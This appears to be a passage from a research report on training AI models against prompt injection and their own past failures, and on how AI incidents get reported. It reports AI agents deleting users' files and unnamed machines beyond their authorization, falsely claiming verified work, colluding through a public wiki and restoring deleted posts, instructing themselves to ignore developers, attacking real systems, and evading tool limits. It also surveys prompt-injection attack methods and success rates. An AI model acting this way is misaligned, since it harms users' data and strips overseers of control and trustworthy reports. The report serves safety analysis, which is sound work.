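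OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in the RL training of GPT-5.6. The model resisted every human-written attack from an earlier contest. On harder tests that OpenAI had kept out of training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks and a whole category of coding tasks, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. When GPT-Red attacked it live, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI reports that the model's general abilities did not suffer.

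Surprisingly, the live attacker did worse than some of the stored attacks. One likely reason is that OpenAI had selected many of the stored attacks for their high success rates, while the live figure is an average over all attempts. Another is that GPT-5.6 had already been trained against attacks from GPT-Red, which was also the live attacker.

Yang and colleagues built a smaller system of this kind. It finds attacks that work on the current model, replays the history up to the step where the model must decide how to respond, and trains the model from there with RL. A step scores 2 points for refusing the attack or −8 for obeying it, plus 1.2 for advancing the user's task or −2.5 for wasting the step. Refusing the attack and advancing the task therefore totals 3.2 points, while refusing it but wasting the step totals −0.5, although the algorithm rescales the safety and progress scores separately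 before combining them. The system cut the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2% on three benchmarks, but Yang and colleagues argue that low attack success rates on standard benchmarks are weaker evidence than they seem.

### Tests with less familiar attacks

A developer's own attacker may miss weaknesses that other attackers would find. In July 2026, Anthropic published a comparison based on 1,130 attacks from a newer public contest, chosen because they worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, and 20.8% against the earlier GPT-5.5. This improvement is much smaller than OpenAI's gains against GPT-Red, which suggests that those gains were partly specific to that attacker. However, Anthropic competes with OpenAI and tested its models through OpenAI's public service, which may have included other safeguards.

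The same document shows that a fixed set of attacks can also be a poor measure of how well Anthropic's own models resist prompt injection, which the company trains them to do with RL. Anthropic tested the models on the contest attacks and, separately, on attacks by professional red-teamers, who had 10 attempts at each of 129 browser scenarios.

| Model | Contest attacks: success within 15 attempts | Browser attacks: successful attempts | Browser scenarios broken at least once |
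|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.9% | 9 of 129 |

Sonnet 5 had the worst score on the contest attacks but the best in the browser. Mythos 5 looked strong on the contest attacks, yet red-teamers succeeded against it in over half of the browser scenarios. It seems to have had a particular weakness in the browser that the contest attacks did not reveal. The red-teamers' ability to adapt probably doesn't fully explain the result, since an adaptive attacker succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts against Mythos 5 on coding and computer-use tasks.

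These figures are for the models without Anthropic's extra safeguards. With safeguards that check both what the model reads and what it tries to do, no browser attack succeeded against Mythos 5.

An attacker's chance of success also depends heavily on the number of attempts. Anthropic reported a 1% success rate for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser test where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts at each environment. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack on the same model succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The tests differ in other ways too, but Anthropic's 1% is the share of attempts that worked, so it does not measure how often a persistent attacker would eventually succeed.

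### The three conditions compared

This table gives attack success rates after training, except in the row for the *Rapid Response* filter, which gives reductions.

| Defence | Source | Same attack | Variant | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter trained on one example of each type | Peng and colleagues | Over 240 times lower | Over 15 times lower | Not tested |
| PIGuard, a filter | Yang and colleagues; Nasr and colleagues | 15% | 33% | 71% |
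| Meta-SecAlign, a trained model | Yang and colleagues; Nasr and colleagues | 6% | 21% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Shi and colleagues | 18% | No separate figure | 54% with email, 95% with the calendar |
| GPT-5.6 | Wallace and colleagues | 0% | 11% to just under 50% | Under 4%, with GPT-Red as the attacker |

Repeated attacks and variants are not always clearly distinct. For example, the old attacks on Gemini involved tools that were not in its training. The rows also differ in model, attacker and goal, so comparing results within a row makes more sense than comparing defences across rows.

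GPT-5.6 is the only model in the table trained on attacks from an attacker that had learned by competing with improving defenders. It is also the only one with a low attack success rate in the adaptive column. This fits the argument for letting the attacker improve, although the attacker, GPT-Red, had finished training before OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. But a fair comparison would need an adaptive attacker that had played no part in the model's training.

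### Whether blocking old attacks is worthwhile

Many attackers probably copy what has already worked. Anthropic points out that one injection on a public web page can affect every agent that reads it, so a single known attack can do harm many times. Real attackers also tend to have fewer advantages than researchers, because they don't know exactly how the target is set up and may get caught if they try repeatedly. Nasr and colleagues are otherwise pessimistic, but they accept that imperfect filters are useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks.

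None of these studies measured how much real abuse relies on old attacks, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Suppose the company's agent faces 1,000 attacks each month, 900 copied from known attacks and 100 new, and all would succeed against the old model. If training blocks 95% of the copies and 10% of the new attacks, 135 still succeed, a drop of 86.5%.

But some of the people behind the 855 blocked copies will try something else. If a third switch to new attacks, about 257 more attacks will succeed, raising the total to roughly 390. The training would still have prevented about 60% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but testing only on the same attacks would have given an estimate of 95%.

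Attackers can also adapt cheaply. Shi and colleagues estimate that creating a highly effective attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. Once one person finds an attack that works, others can copy it, so the company would need to keep adding new records to its training.

Blocking old attacks therefore seems well worth doing, as long as nobody uses the result to justify giving the agent more power. Willison (2026) makes a similar point about an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempted attacks. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for clean test runs, the success rate of similar attempts would be below about 0.05%, if the attempts were independent. That bound doesn't apply to a more skilled attacker. Willison thinks training has made prompt injection much harder, but still advises against using an agent wherever a successful attack could cause irreversible damage. If the company's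 agent can send a customer's whole database to an outside address, the company should require the customer's approval for that step, even if the model scores well on last year's attacks.

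## Evidence from training on models' own past misconduct

Training a careless agent on its past misconduct could have a more lasting effect than training against an attacker, because the agent isn't looking for ways around the last round of training. But this depends on the agent learning the right lesson, which is to find out whose data it is handling before it destroys anything. A high score on the furniture shop's server can't show whether the agent has learned that principle or only how to behave in that scenario.

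Most of the public evidence comes from *system cards*, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. System cards compare one released model with the next, and the two differ in far more than one piece of safety training. A better score for the newer model is therefore weak evidence that any particular piece of training caused the improvement.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

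The first case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that several changes that had each looked useful alone together weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 less than a frank one on the main signal, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.2. With either new signal alone, the frank answer still scores 0.1 higher, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem.

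The pre-release test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the tests measured flattery, though. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. Going back to that version removed the failure without teaching any model to avoid it. It also required an earlier version without the problem, which the company in the disk example may not have. OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to refine its training to steer models away from flattery. It made that promise within days of the withdrawal, so the promise is not evidence that retraining worked.

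### Retraining for conversations about distress

OpenAI did measure the effect of its next large correction. On October 3, 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to recognize distress better and respond with more care (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Over 170 mental health experts helped. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that responses falling short of OpenAI's standards became 65% to 80% less common.

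The Decoder reports that the share of responses that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% on prompts related to psychosis, from 77% to 91% on suicide, and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence. The share of rule-breaking responses fell by about 89%, 61% and 94%, respectively. External experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. This improvement is smaller, but the comparison is with a different model.

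These are large gains, but a model can do well on single prompts and still go wrong over a long conversation. OpenAI later introduced tests in which a simulated user keeps responding to what the model writes. The table shows the share of the model's messages that complied with policy.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
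| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5, as reported in April 2026 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.5, as reported in July 2026 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

The worsening scores in the self-harm column may reflect a change in testing rather than the effect of training wearing off. Non-compliant messages rose from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 to 14.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But as the two rows for GPT-5.5 show, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives that model much higher scores than the GPT-5.6 card does three months later, while the scores for the three older models are identical in both. Perhaps OpenAI carried over the old scores and ran only the newer models under changed conditions. If so, the fair comparison for self-harm is between 86.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is hardly a change.

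OpenAI also simulated the release of GPT-5.6 Sol on ordinary conversations from recent ChatGPT traffic, and predicted that disallowed responses about mental health would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. The simulated users in the table, by contrast, are deliberately difficult, so a model can improve for most people and still fail in the hardest conversations. OpenAI describes recognizing risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

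### Training Codex to leave users' work alone

The longest series of measurements concerns OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the training described earlier, in which a simulated user makes conflicting edits and the model earns reward for leaving them in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) introduces this training. The card warns that an innocent request such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run a destructive command, but the training covers a much narrower case, in which someone edits files while the agent is working.

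OpenAI's main test, which closely resembles that scene, measures whether a model preserves changes that a user makes during a task. In a second test, which appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the agent must undo its own changes after a long run without touching anyone else's. Higher scores are better in both.

| Model | Avoids destroying a user's changes | Preserves the user's work in long clean-up tasks |
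|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | Not reported |

The first column is weaker evidence for the training's effect than it looks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model whose card describes the simulated user, improved on its predecessor by 0.05, only slightly more than the predecessor's own gain of 0.04. The largest jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) also describes new prompt instructions to clear up conflicting edits with the user before proceeding. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gain came from changes to the weights rather than the prompt.

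The second column suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex learned a narrow lesson. It did much better than GPT-5.2-Codex when a user edited files during the task, but it preserved the user's work less often in long clean-up tasks. A model that had learned to protect other people's work in general should have improved on both. OpenAI then trained its agents on the clean-up scenario, with simulated user work to protect, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.53.

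GPT-5.3-Codex's low score for preserving users' work may reflect a failure to track its own changes rather than a lack of care. An agent can't preserve the user's changes if it has lost track of which changes were its own, and GPT-5.3-Codex reverted its own work perfectly only 1% of the time. This probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because with GPT-5.5 perfect reversion rose from 18% to 52%, while the score for preserving users' work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57.

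Under either explanation, a good score on servers with a full disk gives the disk company no reason to expect a good score when the agent has to clean up after a ten-hour job.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the deleted files

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company evaluated and deployed earlier models with extra prompting to protect users' data. It trained GPT-5.6, which it released on July 9, 2026, to avoid overwriting that data even without the extra prompting, so that the model could work more independently.

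GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5. The two tied at 0.44 on a stricter measure that also requires a correct solution, so Sol finished about 53% of the tasks in which it left the user's work alone, and GPT-5.5 about 50%. thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the move from prompting to training but called overwrite avoidance "a scary place to see performance going backwards". OpenAI does not specify whether GPT-5.5 had the extra prompting. If it did, the lower score may come from removing the prompt, and Sol's training might have taught it more caution than GPT-5.5 had without the prompt.

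Before release, OpenAI also replayed employees' coding sessions with Sol and GPT-5.5 and had a monitor grade the results for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI reports that Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5 in the replays, and that real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size, although the absolute rates were low.

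In one internal session, the user had authorized Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone.

About a week after the release, users began to report similar losses. According to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, the technology investor Matt Shumer said the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos said it had deleted his entire production database.

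Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said that most of the deletions happened when users had given Codex full access to their computers without a sandbox or automatic review (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to change the setting that tells programs where the user's personal folder is, to point it to a temporary folder, and deleted the personal folder by mistake. That could explain the loss of a database stored in that folder, but not of one on another server.

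In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports asking Codex to delete unnecessary files from one project. Codex instead began deleting files across the whole drive, and the user lost about 700 GB. The user says the model was a version of GPT-5.4. Nobody has confirmed the post, but if it is accurate, the problem existed before OpenAI dropped the extra prompting.

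### What the recurrence proves

The deletions prove that several generations of training had not made Codex safe with users' files. One lost home folder is enough to prove this. It would be unwise to give an agent unrestricted access because it scored 0.83 or even 0.90.

The July cases don't prove that OpenAI's training failed at its purpose, which was to teach models to leave a user's conflicting edits alone. As Sottiaux describes them, the model deleted the user's files by mistake while trying to delete a temporary folder. Under the aviation-style framework used earlier for assigning causes, this is an error of action execution or understanding, and even a model that reliably protects files it recognizes as someone else's could make it. The session with the three virtual machines is better evidence against the training, because Sol recognized that it lacked the named targets and went ahead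 with other machines.

The reports also provide little evidence about whether Sol was worse than earlier models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* repeats OpenAI's figure of "a handful" of cases, without the number of sessions. Six cases in 10 million full-access sessions, for example, would be a rate of 0.6 per million. At that rate, GPT-5.5 would have a 55% chance of producing no cases in a million such sessions, and if it produced none, users would conclude that the new model had introduced the problem. OpenAI's replay of the same sessions with both models is stronger evidence of a decline, even though its simulator was imperfect. A judge asked to pick the real continuation chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

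OpenAI suspects that the increase in severe actions came partly from Sol's greater persistence, especially at the highest reasoning-effort settings. Standing instructions that stress persistence could make the problem worse. If so, training for one purpose worked against training for another. An agent trained to persist will more often face situations where the easiest way forward is to delete something, so OpenAI should repeat its deletion tests after every later round of training, including rounds unrelated to deletion.

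OpenAI first responded mostly with changes outside the model. It updated its documentation, steered users towards safer permission settings and added safeguards. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an unsigned summary that cites no sources, reports that the company also used RL safety training against destructive behaviour. If so, this would be one of the clearest public examples of a failure in live use leading to new RL training, but the summary does not include any measurements of the training's effect.

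The next model, GPT-6 Astra, may have improved. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in OpenAI's tests the model was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions and stay within its authorized scope. AISI's simulated security exercises suggested the opposite, but Astra usually recognized that they were simulated, so neither set of tests establishes how it treats real files.

### Better in chat and worse in agent tasks

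Sol's results show why a company should test for misconduct in the setting where it matters. In OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented how much work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, and calculator hacking did not appear. But in the simulation of employees' coding sessions, severe misbehaviour increased.

The same kind of dishonesty could therefore become less common in conversation while persisting in longer work. In one coding session, Sol updated a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't. Its script had been given the expected answer.

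These results are enough to show that good behaviour in chat is a poor guide to behaviour in agent tasks. The disk company, for example, could train its model to answer questions about backups perfectly and still learn very little about how it uses a delete command. The results don't come from a controlled comparison of chat training with agent training, because OpenAI's employees use the model for different work and at higher effort than most ChatGPT users, and the two simulations count different kinds of misconduct.

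Another of OpenAI's tests comes closer to separating a specific correction from a general improvement. It reuses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Sol repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall.

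Sol may have learned the corrections without becoming much more accurate, but OpenAI does not say that it trained on these conversations, and the way it chose them could produce the same pattern. Each conversation is in the test because an earlier model made a particular error. A new model with different weaknesses would repeat fewer of those errors and make others instead. The two counts are still useful together. In the disk case, the company should count both deletions of backups and any other loss of customers' data, because a fall in the first count alone could mean that the agent has started overwriting backups instead of deleting them.

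### Alignment training and a held-out test

Stronger evidence that a lesson can generalize comes from Anthropic's work after its models attacked real systems during security tests. The company was especially concerned about *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task.

The problem had appeared before in milder forms. Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' credentials. Anthropic had described such behaviour in earlier system cards, but its pre-release checks did not reveal how serious the problem was in Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. Knowing about the failure in one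 setting did not help the company find it in another.

Anthropic then built a test for biased reasoning and kept it out of training. Biased reasoning had generally declined across its production models since the Claude 4 series, with the lowest rates in Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Like a trend across system cards, this decline is hard to attribute to any one cause because many things changed between models. But Anthropic also found that adding more alignment environments to RL reduced biased reasoning on the held-out test.

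That result is more informative because it concerns a change to training and the models had not been trained on the test. It suggests that they learned something more general than how to respond correctly in a few familiar scenarios. Anthropic concludes only that the extra environments may account for some of the recent improvement.

Even after the new training, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in about a third of runs of the rebuilt Mythos 5 incident, though only after calling it a simulation. The training may have taught the models to reason more fairly in many situations, but not in exercises where they are told to attack something.

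In Anthropic's experiment with 80 environments that a model could cheat in, the trained model went on to misbehave in simulations very different from its training tasks. This doesn't show that good habits generalize as widely, because a habit such as checking archive folders is useful in only a few tasks, while getting reward by any means is useful in almost all of them.

### Comparing narrow training with broad training

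The company could test which lesson the model learns from its training by training three copies of it, each with the same number of attempts. The first copy is trained on deletion tasks like the one at the furniture shop. The second is trained on varied tasks involving other people's property, such as editing a shared document, closing an account or cancelling a booking, with a grader that rewards finding out what the owner would accept. The third is trained only on ordinary work.

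The company then tests all three copies on new deletion tasks and on tasks where the danger is overwriting a colleague's changes. If the first copy does best on deletions but no better than the third on overwriting, it has learned only the specific situation it was trained on. If the second copy does well on both, broad training has taught it the general principle, and the company may need fewer rebuilt incidents than it thought. The third copy is needed for comparison because ordinary training also makes models more or less careful.

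Released models can't provide this comparison. The base model, the prompts and the practice tasks all changed across OpenAI's sequence of Codex scores, so even the difference between GPT-5.3-Codex's two scores could have several explanations. Three training runs would cost more than one, but the company could cut the cost by training only a small adapter for each copy.

A developer should expect to use both broad and narrow practice tasks. Broad tasks may leave out the details that made the original failure tempting, such as a misleading folder name and a customer in a hurry. Narrow tasks include those details but reward any shortcut that works on them.

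### When a record of misconduct becomes an example

Training on a log of a failure can also make a model more likely to repeat it, because training a language model to predict text makes it more likely to produce similar text. If the company put Ingrid Solberg's session into its general training data, the next model would be a little more likely to call an unexamined folder "old archives" and delete it. There is no reason to expect the model to learn from the session as a warning unless something in the text marks it as one.

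RL environments reduce both this risk and the risk of memorization, because the new model learns from its own attempts. Fine-tuning on a corrected run needs more care. Suppose the run has 40 logged steps followed by five new ones in which the agent stops and asks. The company should train only on the five new steps, because training on all 45 would mostly reinforce text from the agent that made the mistake.

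Records of misconduct can also reach a training set through publication. Anthropic published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that other researchers could study it. This makes the company's account easier to check, but the transcript contains long stretches of reasoning that excuse an attack on real systems. Because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, a later model, perhaps another company's, could learn from it as an example.

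A publisher can reduce the danger by putting a unique string of characters in every copy, so that developers can find and remove the file. That works only if they search for the string and nobody reposts the text without it. Removing all text about AI misconduct would go too far, because it would also remove explanations of why the actions were wrong. OpenAI's plans for its training data after the Hugging Face break-in also separate text that could reinforce bad behaviour from text that explains its risks. For the disk failure, that would mean keeping the raw session out of general training text but leaving in a plain account of how a clinic lost its only backup, with the names and details changed.

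## Why failures may go unreported

A company can recreate only the failures that somebody records and passes on. In the disk case, an engineer who notices the missing backup can keep quiet, the company can keep the session to itself, and the clinic can refuse to share its copy. An outside evaluator who sees the same agent destroy a backup in a test can withhold the details. Once developers train on failures, each of these parties has new reasons both for and against reporting them.

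Any claim that using failures for training makes people report fewer of them is an inference from people's incentives. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out when people will report their own offences, and Ezell and colleagues describe what AI incident databases lack, but neither work measures this effect. The public record of the 2026 incidents doesn't settle the question either.

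### When silence is cheaper

In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, someone who has caused harm can report it and pay a certain sanction *r*, or stay silent and risk an inspection. The inspection happens with probability *p*, always reveals the harm and leads to a larger sanction *s*. A firm that cares only about its average cost reports if

*r* ≤ *ps*

Suppose a firm that doesn't report a failure has a 20% chance of a $10 million penalty. Staying silent costs it $2 million on average, so a risk-neutral firm would report only if reporting cost less than that. A risk-averse firm would report even if it cost somewhat more.

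A regulator can set the fine for self-reported harm at $2 million without weakening deterrence, because a firm that causes harm expects to pay that much whether or not it reports. The regulator also no longer has to inspect the firms that report. If 300 out of 1,000 firms caused harm and the regulator inspects a fifth of those that haven't reported, it makes 200 inspections when nobody reports and 140 when all 300 do.

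The discount for reporting has to be large to work, in this case $8 million off a $10 million penalty. Kaplow and Shavell suggest three reasons why people don't report: real discounts are often too small, people may underestimate the penalty or not realize they have done anything reportable, and some know they are unlikely to be caught.

An AI company that reports a failure may face bad publicity, lawsuits or a delayed release, and attackers may copy the failure. To use the failure for training, the company only needs to record it internally. Publishing it adds nothing to the company's own training and may help its competitors. Training use therefore gives companies more reason to keep good records without giving them more reason to share them.

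Successful training could make a company less likely to report a failure. Suppose the retrained agent stops deleting backups, and the chance that outsiders ever discover the old deletions falls from 20% to 8%. If discovery would cost the company $10 million, the expected cost of staying silent falls from $2 million to $0.8 million. A company that would have reported at a cost of $1 million now stays silent because that is cheaper. But a company with a working fix can announce it together with the fault, which is less embarrassing. If that lowers the cost of reporting to $0.5 million, the company reports after all. Both effects are inferences, and either could be larger in a given case.

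Not every failure is worth reporting to a regulator. Kaplow and Shavell also consider the case where collecting a payment costs the regulator *d* and an inspection costs *c*. If *p* is the chance of inspection, self-reporting then saves money only if *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*d*. With a 20% chance of inspection, an inspection has to cost more than four times as much as collecting a payment. Coding agents often make small mistakes, so a duty to report them all could easily cost more than it saved.

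### Staff, customers and evaluators

An engineer who reports the deleted backup has more to gain if the company trains on failures, because the report may lead to a better model. But the report may also delay a release, and it draws attention to whoever gave the agent permission to delete anything. Angelucci and Han, two economists who study corporate crime, note that schemes that reward companies for reporting often also protect the employees involved, while schemes for employees who report are rare. An engineer may therefore be protected only if the company decides to come forward.

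Reporting a failure outside the company is even riskier. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, among its examples of misconduct. Companies have good reasons for such rules, since logs contain users' data and sometimes details of unfixed weaknesses. The law may protect employees who go to a regulator, but it usually protects them less if they go to a newspaper.

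A business customer that reports a failure bears most of the cost and gets little of the benefit. Suppose Solberg's clinic would spend $5,000 on legal review and staff time to share its session, and the lesson would save the agent's 1,000 business customers $50,000 in total. Sharing is worthwhile overall, but the clinic's share of the saving is only $50. The clinic would also have to expose its patients' folders and admit that it had only one backup. A developer could pay the clinic for the session, or accept a rewritten version that the clinic had already checked.

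Developers can find some failures without a customer's help. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether agents built on its models interpret instructions properly when they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. The system can stop a conversation, though OpenAI warns that it misses some problems and flags some legitimate work. For ChatGPT, OpenAI also uses AI judges to look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and assess whether the model was to blame. This search covers only users whose settings allow such use of their data. People with sensitive work seem likely to opt out more often, which would leave their problems underrepresented among the failures it finds.

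A failure shows an outside evaluator that its test works, but if the developer trains on the full transcripts, the evaluator has to build a new test. To protect the test, the evaluator could share only some of its scenarios, such as 40 out of 100, or describe the failure in general terms, but the developer would then have less to train on. This is a reason to limit what the developer gets, not what the public learns about the failure, although a detailed public account would also end up in training data.

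### The wiki incident

The clearest recent case of a company not disclosing a failure involves OpenAI and a dormant German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI's agents first managed to write to the wiki on May 24, 2026, and went on to make roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. The agents were doing timed tasks that involved looking things up online, and used the wiki to pass each other answers. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents put up backups.

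Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on the site on June 21, and the editing stopped the next day. The independent researchers who reconstructed the deleted pages took this as a sign that staff had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the incident eleven weeks later, on September 5, after the researchers and Reuters had made it public.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't answer the claim about executives. Two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask about similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer.

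OpenAI says it had treated misalignment as a research question, to be covered in publications such as system cards, whereas the Hugging Face break-in was a security incident with an established response. This would fit Kaplow and Shavell's point that people may not recognize what they have done as reportable. That view would also have been convenient in July and August, when OpenAI was already dealing with the break-in. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI failed to see the misalignment as reportable or found it convenient not to report it. It also doesn't suggest that OpenAI kept quiet so that it could use the posts for training.

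The wiki shows how much detection can depend on luck. The agents wrote on a public site that kept its edit history, and many of their account names referred to OpenAI. If the agents had used a private server, outsiders would probably never have found them.

### The new disclosure frameworks

OpenAI responded that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing misalignment incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The company said that neither it nor the wider industry had such a standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does have a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders, so what lacked a standard was misbehaviour that nobody had classed as critical.

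Eleven days later, the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, summarize them:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own summaries telling itself to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data.
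- A model looked for other people's leaked credentials, failed to get the information it wanted, and made up earnings figures.
- Models twice uploaded files to public websites without asking the user.
- Models used an internal software repository to exchange answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate.
- Cooperating agents put a workbook on public hosting services, although they had instructions to use only local files.

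All six failures were found during training or evaluation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). None happened while a customer was using the product, as when Codex deleted home folders in July. OpenAI intends the framework to cover deployment too, but the first batch doesn't show whether it will.

The dates also suggest that failures can go unnoticed for months. OpenAI says it observed the six behaviours in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice the October failure.

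Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI aims to report it within six business days, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, and security or legal obligations can delay the release of details. Employees who want to disclose an incident and are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

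If OpenAI had put the wiki incident on the 12-day track on June 22, the public would have heard about it in early July, two months earlier than it did. But the slower track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties, and the wiki belonged to a third party, so the framework might have allowed a long delay in the case that prompted it. The appeal to senior leadership would also have been little use if executives were asking for silence, as Reuters' sources said.

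Anthropic has not set comparable deadlines, but it is trying to publish standalone reports more often, in addition to the system cards that accompany new models and the risk reports that appear every three to six months. One such report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data, and evading limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

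The report doesn't name the affected organizations, some of which are US government agencies, and gives less detail than it otherwise would, because the organizations asked for this and naming them could reveal weaknesses in their systems. Those reasons are sound, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgement that little harm resulted. Letting someone independent see the unedited version would help.

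### What the law requires

The legal duties are narrower than the voluntary frameworks, and they are mostly duties to tell governments.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
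| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | The state |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents involving models that pose systemic risk | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover events like the wiki incident. California's definition supports his claim. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The wiki agents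 did try to hide from people who were limiting their communication, but it would be hard to argue that cheating on lookup tasks materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU's rules have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the code of practice, so the company's statement that no standard existed needs qualification. But a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly count as a security breach or serious harm. The European Commission confirmed receiving OpenAI's report about the wiki but would not say when. Even a prompt report would not have informed the public or other developers, because reports under the code stay with the authorities.

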